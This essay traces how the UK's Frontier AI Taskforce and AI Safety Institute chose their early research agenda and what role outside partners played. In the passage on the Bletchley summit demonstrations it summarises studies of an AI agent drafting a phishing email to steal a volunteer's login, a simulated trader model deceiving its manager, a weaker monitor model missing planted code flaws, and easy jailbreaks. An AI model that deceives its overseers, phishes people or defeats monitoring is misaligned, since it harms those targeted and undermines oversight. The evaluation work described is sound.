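The Center for AI Safety was best known for a one-sentence statement, published on 30 May 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other "societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

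The statement gave no probability or date for extinction and proposed no policy. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought disaster was likely could both sign it. It was strong evidence that many leading figures took the danger seriously, but not that they agreed on how great it was or what governments should do about it.

Just over three months later, the Taskforce announced that it would work with the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, and his team to "interface with and enable the broader scientific community" before the summit. This might have meant introducing researchers to officials, suggesting people to invite or collecting scientists' views. In its second progress report, the Taskforce again named the center as a partner but did not describe anything the center had done.

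No meeting, paper or list of contacts from the partnership with the Center for AI Safety appears to be public. Unlike the Taskforce's progress reports, the AI Safety Institute's February 2024 account of its early research and the summit demonstrations summarised work with Trail of Bits, Faculty, METR, Apollo and Redwood. It did not credit the center or the other two partners discussed here with any of that work. The center may still have been useful, since introductions between scientists rarely leave a published record. It may also have had some influence through the Taskforce's own researchers, at least one of whom had worked there.

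### Why its selection divided opinion

To people worried about extinction, the center was an obvious choice. It had just persuaded rival companies and eminent academics to sign the same one-sentence statement, and a new government team with eight weeks to prepare for a summit needed someone who could get a response from such people. Choosing the center could also reassure those who had complained that officials were avoiding the subject of extinction.

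Critics could see the same statement as a reason to choose someone else. The center had taken a side in one of the field's sharpest disputes, and its job was now to connect the government with scientists in general. A researcher who thought that talk of extinction distracted people from discrimination or job losses might not have trusted it to pass on that view. The chief executives' signatures added to the concerns of anyone who already suspected that the companies were setting the agenda.

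The critics had the better argument about this task. The center was well suited to reaching scientists who shared its concerns, but the Taskforce already had Bengio, Christiano and several partners who could do that. The Taskforce needed more help reaching sceptics. Officials could evidently find some of them without the center, because Arvind Narayanan helped review the government's discussion paper.

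The choice of the center does not seem to have put off every sceptic. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity. In his February 2024 progress report, Hogarth quoted LeCun's hope that the new institute would "bring hard data" to a field full of speculation. LeCun welcomed the prospect of reliable tests, which the institute could offer to both sides of the extinction debate.

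## Whether the partners shaped the early programme

The AI Safety Institute's early programme covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, autonomous systems and social effects. The eleven partners worked on nearly all of these subjects, but that does not show who chose the subjects. The partners might have persuaded the government to study them. Hogarth and ministers might have decided first and then picked organisations whose work fitted. Or the partners might have made up for a shortage of researchers for a few months, until the Taskforce had hired enough to do most of the work itself.

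If the partners set the agenda, their particular concerns should appear in government plans only after they arrived, and subjects without a partner should be missing. If Hogarth and ministers set it, the main subjects should appear in official statements before September 2023, including subjects the Taskforce had found nobody to study. If new staff soon took over the work, the institute should have published its own tests and tools in 2024 and relied less on partners as it grew. More than one explanation could be right, because some people could have decided which dangers mattered while others designed the tests for them.

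### Official statements before September 2023

The April 2023 announcement was mostly about using AI, and it promised safety only in general terms. It mentioned two people who later had formal roles. The UK government said that Matt Clifford would advise on developing the Taskforce until it had a chair. It also quoted Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty, who welcomed the money and said it would help to protect national security. Clifford's advisory role put him in a good position to influence the plan, but Warner's supportive quotation is much weaker evidence that he was in such a position too.

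Ministers became more specific within weeks. On 24 May, Sunak and the heads of AI laboratories discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", according to the UK government. When the government appointed Hogarth in June, it said access to companies' models would help build better evaluations. In July, Viscount Camrose told the Lords that the government had noted warnings about biosecurity and artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks), "however uncertain" they might be, according to LBC's *House of Lords could be replaced by bots with ‘higher productivity’*.

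Before he joined the government, Hogarth had also urged AI companies to slow their race and invest more in alignment research. He did so in an April 2023 essay for the Financial Times, according to a summary by Longreads, a website that recommends articles. Given these views, it is unsurprising that as chair he chose ARC Evals, Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

The government had therefore proposed the broad subjects before the partners joined. It does not appear to have proposed more specific tests by then, such as whether a model could copy itself or deceive the people overseeing it, but the partners were not the only possible source of those ideas. *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023), published on 5 July, lists priorities that closely resemble the later programme. Jack Clark worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

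Clark put access to models first, then tests for misuse, especially where officials could check the results against classified information, and tests for alignment. He suggested, for example, asking a model how it might break out of its closed test environment and checking whether it withheld information. He ranked social effects lower because he thought universities and other groups were at least as well placed to study them. There is no sign that Hogarth used the essay as a plan, but it shows that someone outside the eleven partners could reach much the same list.

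The announcement dates are an imperfect test of the partners' influence. Trail of Bits began work on 24 July, more than six weeks before the Taskforce named it, and ARC Evals had published its first findings about GPT-4 and Claude in March. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee in September that "we have chosen to prioritise the national security risks up front", but added that people in the "frontier community" had pointed out the dangers. His team made the choice, but some future partners may well have been among the people who gave the warnings.

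### The summit demonstrations

The Taskforce divided its demonstrations at Bletchley into misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. These themes match four of the summit's discussion sessions. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) cover the sessions on loss of control and on AI's integration into society. *The AI Safety Summit is over*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers those on misuse and "unpredictable advances". Since the government organised the summit, the four themes probably came from the summit's agenda rather than from the partners.

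Officials gave some themes more weight than others. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* said that the meeting would focus on misuse and loss of control, but that the government did not want to minimise wider risks to society.

In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute described much of the research that the Taskforce and its partners had prepared for the summit.

| Theme | Research | Who did it |
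|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Whether language models help a novice carry out a cyberattack | Trail of Bits with the Taskforce |
| Misuse | How easily users can get round a model's safeguards | Faculty with the Taskforce |
| Misuse | How well models answer microbiology questions | The Taskforce's own researchers |
| Societal harm | Stereotypes in images and bias in career advice | The Taskforce |
| Loss of human control | An AI agent's attempt to steal a student's login details | ARC Evals |
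| Loss of human control | Insider trading by a simulated trader | Apollo Research |
| Loss of human control | Whether a weaker model can find faults in a stronger model's code | Redwood Research |
| Unpredictable progress | Not described | Not stated |

Partners mattered most to the session on loss of control, where they supplied all three pieces of research. ARC Evals told its agent to obtain the login details of a student who had volunteered for the test. The agent researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from. Apollo had a model act as a trader and showed that it might deceive its manager. Redwood had one model write code containing deliberate weaknesses and a less capable model look for them. The less capable model missed them about half the time.

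Together, the three studies argued that agents were learning to act on their own, that they might deceive people, and that one obvious way of supervising them did not work well. The Taskforce would probably have had little to show on this subject without its partners, so the partners did influence what delegates heard about it. But the government had already chosen loss of control as a subject for the summit, and at least some of the research was not new. The institute acknowledged that partners had done part of the work for the demonstrations on their own.

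The Taskforce had a larger part in the research on misuse, which the institute later summarised. Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into tasks, and its specialists judged how well language models performed each one compared with an expert. They concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The study did not properly measure how much the models helped novices, because nobody tested novices working without one. Faculty found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

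The Taskforce's own researchers gave 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023 and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60%. A small team can run such a test quickly once it has the questions. Planning a cyberattack or breaking safeguards takes more specialised skill, so the Taskforce hired companies for that work.

The institute described the research on societal harm as its own, although two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project were on secondment to the Taskforce at the time. Only five of the eleven partners are credited in the research on misuse and loss of control. RAND, Gryphon Scientific, Advai, OpenMined and the Center for AI Safety may have helped in other ways, but their absence from the credits makes it hard to argue that the partners as a group set the agenda.

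The theme of unpredictable progress is the best evidence that the programme's themes came from inside government. No partner specialised in forecasting AI progress, but Hogarth cared deeply about it. He had told the Lords that the computing power available to a single model had grown 100-million-fold in a decade, and that exponential growth always takes people by surprise.

### The institute's first priorities

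The UK government's plan for the new institute, published during the summit, listed four subjects for early evaluations. Three closely match themes of the demonstrations, and the fourth was how well a system's safeguards and security withstand attack.

| Priority in November 2023 | Closest summit theme | Partners with related work |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that can help or harm | Misuse | Trail of Bits, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, RAND |
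| Societal impacts | Societal harm | Collective Intelligence Project |
| System safety and security | None | Advai, Faculty |
| Loss of control | Loss of human control | ARC Evals, Apollo Research, Redwood Research |

Every priority had at least one partner, but this is weak evidence that the partners chose the list. The headings are so broad that almost any organisation working on AI safety would fit under one of them.

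Several details of the plans were close to the partners' areas of expertise. On loss of control, officials planned to test whether systems could deceive their operators, "autonomously replicate" or adapt to human attempts to intervene. This was very close to the "autonomous replication and adaptation" that ARC Evals had been testing for AI companies. Officials also proposed secure ways to use sensitive data with a model, which was OpenMined's specialty. On safeguards, they wanted to learn from safety-critical infrastructure, the field in which Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits had trained.

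These resemblances suggest, but do not prove, that partners influenced how the institute planned to study its subjects. The government's researchers could have found the same ideas in published work.

By contrast, the government evidently put societal impacts on its list without needing a partner to suggest the subject. Officials planned to build on work by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two research programmes on responsible AI. None of these was among the eleven partners, and officials did not mention the Collective Intelligence Project.

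By February 2024, the AI Safety Institute had narrowed its plans. The November list of dual-use dangers had included persuasion and large-scale disinformation as well as cybercrime, biology, chemistry and weapons. The institute now limited its work on misuse to cyberattacks and chemical and biological dangers. It said it had concentrated on serious and plausible risks that its own staff or a partner had the skills to test.

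This is the strongest direct evidence that the partners affected the programme. The institute was more likely to start on a subject if somebody was available to test it, and by then it had worked with Trail of Bits on cyberattacks and Gryphon on biology. The companies could have this effect without lobbying anyone. But Hogarth's team had picked them after deciding to put national security first, so their influence on the later plan partly resulted from the leadership's earlier choices.

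### Staff and partners in 2024

The institute's progress reports show how quickly its own team grew. The figure of ten researchers comes from Hogarth's evidence to the Lords.

| Date | Researchers | Combined experience | Partners | Original partners named in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 10 | Over 50 years | 4, plus 2 "engaging" | 6 |
| October 2023 | Not given | 150 years | 11 | 11 |
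| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years | Over 20 | None |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not given | Not given | None |

In his February report, Hogarth mentioned only three partners, all newer ones. He said Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse were helping the "in-house team" to build tests. The original eleven partners had not necessarily left. Hogarth may have omitted them because they were no longer news, and four days later the institute published the account that credited five of them with work for the summit.

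By then the institute had started testing companies' models before release. In May it published its first technical results, from tests run in April on models already available to the public. For each task, testers recorded whether the model complied with a harmful request, gave a correct answer or completed a job such as a coding challenge. The AI Safety Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) explains that a language model graded some of the replies and that staff checked a sample of its grades against human grades where necessary. Other testers could repeat this method more easily than the expert judgements that Trail of Bits had used the year before.

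The tests still covered familiar subjects, which Hogarth's summary in the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report lists as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. He reported that even basic jailbreaks worked, which agreed with Faculty's earlier findings. He gave no results on societal impacts, although the institute had promised in February to study them.

The institute had also written its own testing software, Inspect, which lets different organisations run the same tests on a model. Ministers called it "homegrown" when they released it publicly on 10 May, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. Hogarth added that the institute's own AI agents ranked in the top three on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants. Six months earlier, the Taskforce had relied on ARC Evals to show what agents could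 do. This is good evidence that the institute's staff were taking over work from its partners.

The institute bought more outside help while it was hiring researchers, which suggests that its own staff had not taken over all of the partners' work. Faculty and Gryphon received contracts starting in January 2024 that came to nearly £1.45 million after an extension, more than the £1.32 million in known contracts for all four paid partners in 2023.

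Some of those researchers came from the partners. In September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce said its team included people with experience at Redwood and the Center for AI Safety. The Taskforce therefore drew at least three people from partner organisations that autumn, including the two founders on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project. The figure is probably higher, but the Taskforce did not publish a full list.

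Three people could influence a team of about ten, and one of them, Saffron Huang, helped to start the group that studied societal impacts. But the four people Hogarth named as research directors or chief technology officer in May 2024 came from universities and AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, for example, had led a team at Google DeepMind working on the alignment of very capable AI. In July 2023, a potential recruit had told Hogarth that he might never be able to hire someone like Irving. Once Irving joined, the institute had its own senior expert on the subject for which the Taskforce had depended most on partners.

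Each explanation therefore accounts for a different part of the programme. Hogarth and ministers chose the main subjects. The partners supplied most of the early research on loss of control and much of the specialised work on misuse, which affected what the institute could study first. By May 2024, the institute's own staff were running tests and building the tools, though outside companies still did some of the work. The claim that the partners set the agenda is the weakest, because the government had named the main dangers before it announced any partners.

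### The institute since 2025

The largest change to the institute's remit came from a new government. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the institute would study serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. His department would deal with bias in other ways, including a competition for new methods to tackle it.

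About fifteen months after the founding paper, Kyle's decision reversed part of the 2023 plan, which had included tests for biased answers and systematic discrimination. Hogarth had presented leaving out such work to the Lords as a matter of timing. The decision made the omission permanent, at least for bias, which ministers had decided belonged elsewhere.

Loss of control remained a concern after the change. Kyle warned that dangers might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and cited the international report led by Yoshua Bengio. That citation is clearer evidence of Bengio's influence on the institute's direction than anything known about the advisory board.

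Kyle also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The collaborators he named were state bodies or government-backed programmes, such as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. He was describing work across government, so his omission of the original partners doesn't show that they had left. The link between AI researchers and security officials, which Hogarth had made a central aim in 2023, had lasted.

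In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the newly formed Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The institute is now closer to the Prime Minister, to whom Hogarth had jointly reported from the start. The move was part of a wider reorganisation of government departments, and there is no reason to think the partners influenced it.

The institute had a strong reputation by then. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that it was the only organisation outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, so that it could look for vulnerabilities. In 2023, the Taskforce had needed outside organisations partly because they had experience testing companies' models, which most of its own staff lacked. The institute now has experience and access that few of its original partners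 can match.

METR, formerly ARC Evals, has the clearest continuing tie to the institute. It lists the institute as a partner and funder, and the institute uses its time-horizon method. Apollo's connection is looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for which the institute provides the secretariat, lists Charlotte Stix of Apollo as a contributor, but she could have taken part without a partnership between Apollo and the institute. OpenMined worked with the institute on its 2024 pilot. Other original partners may still work for the institute without this being public, since the institute keeps the details of its testing methods confidential and publishes only some of its results.
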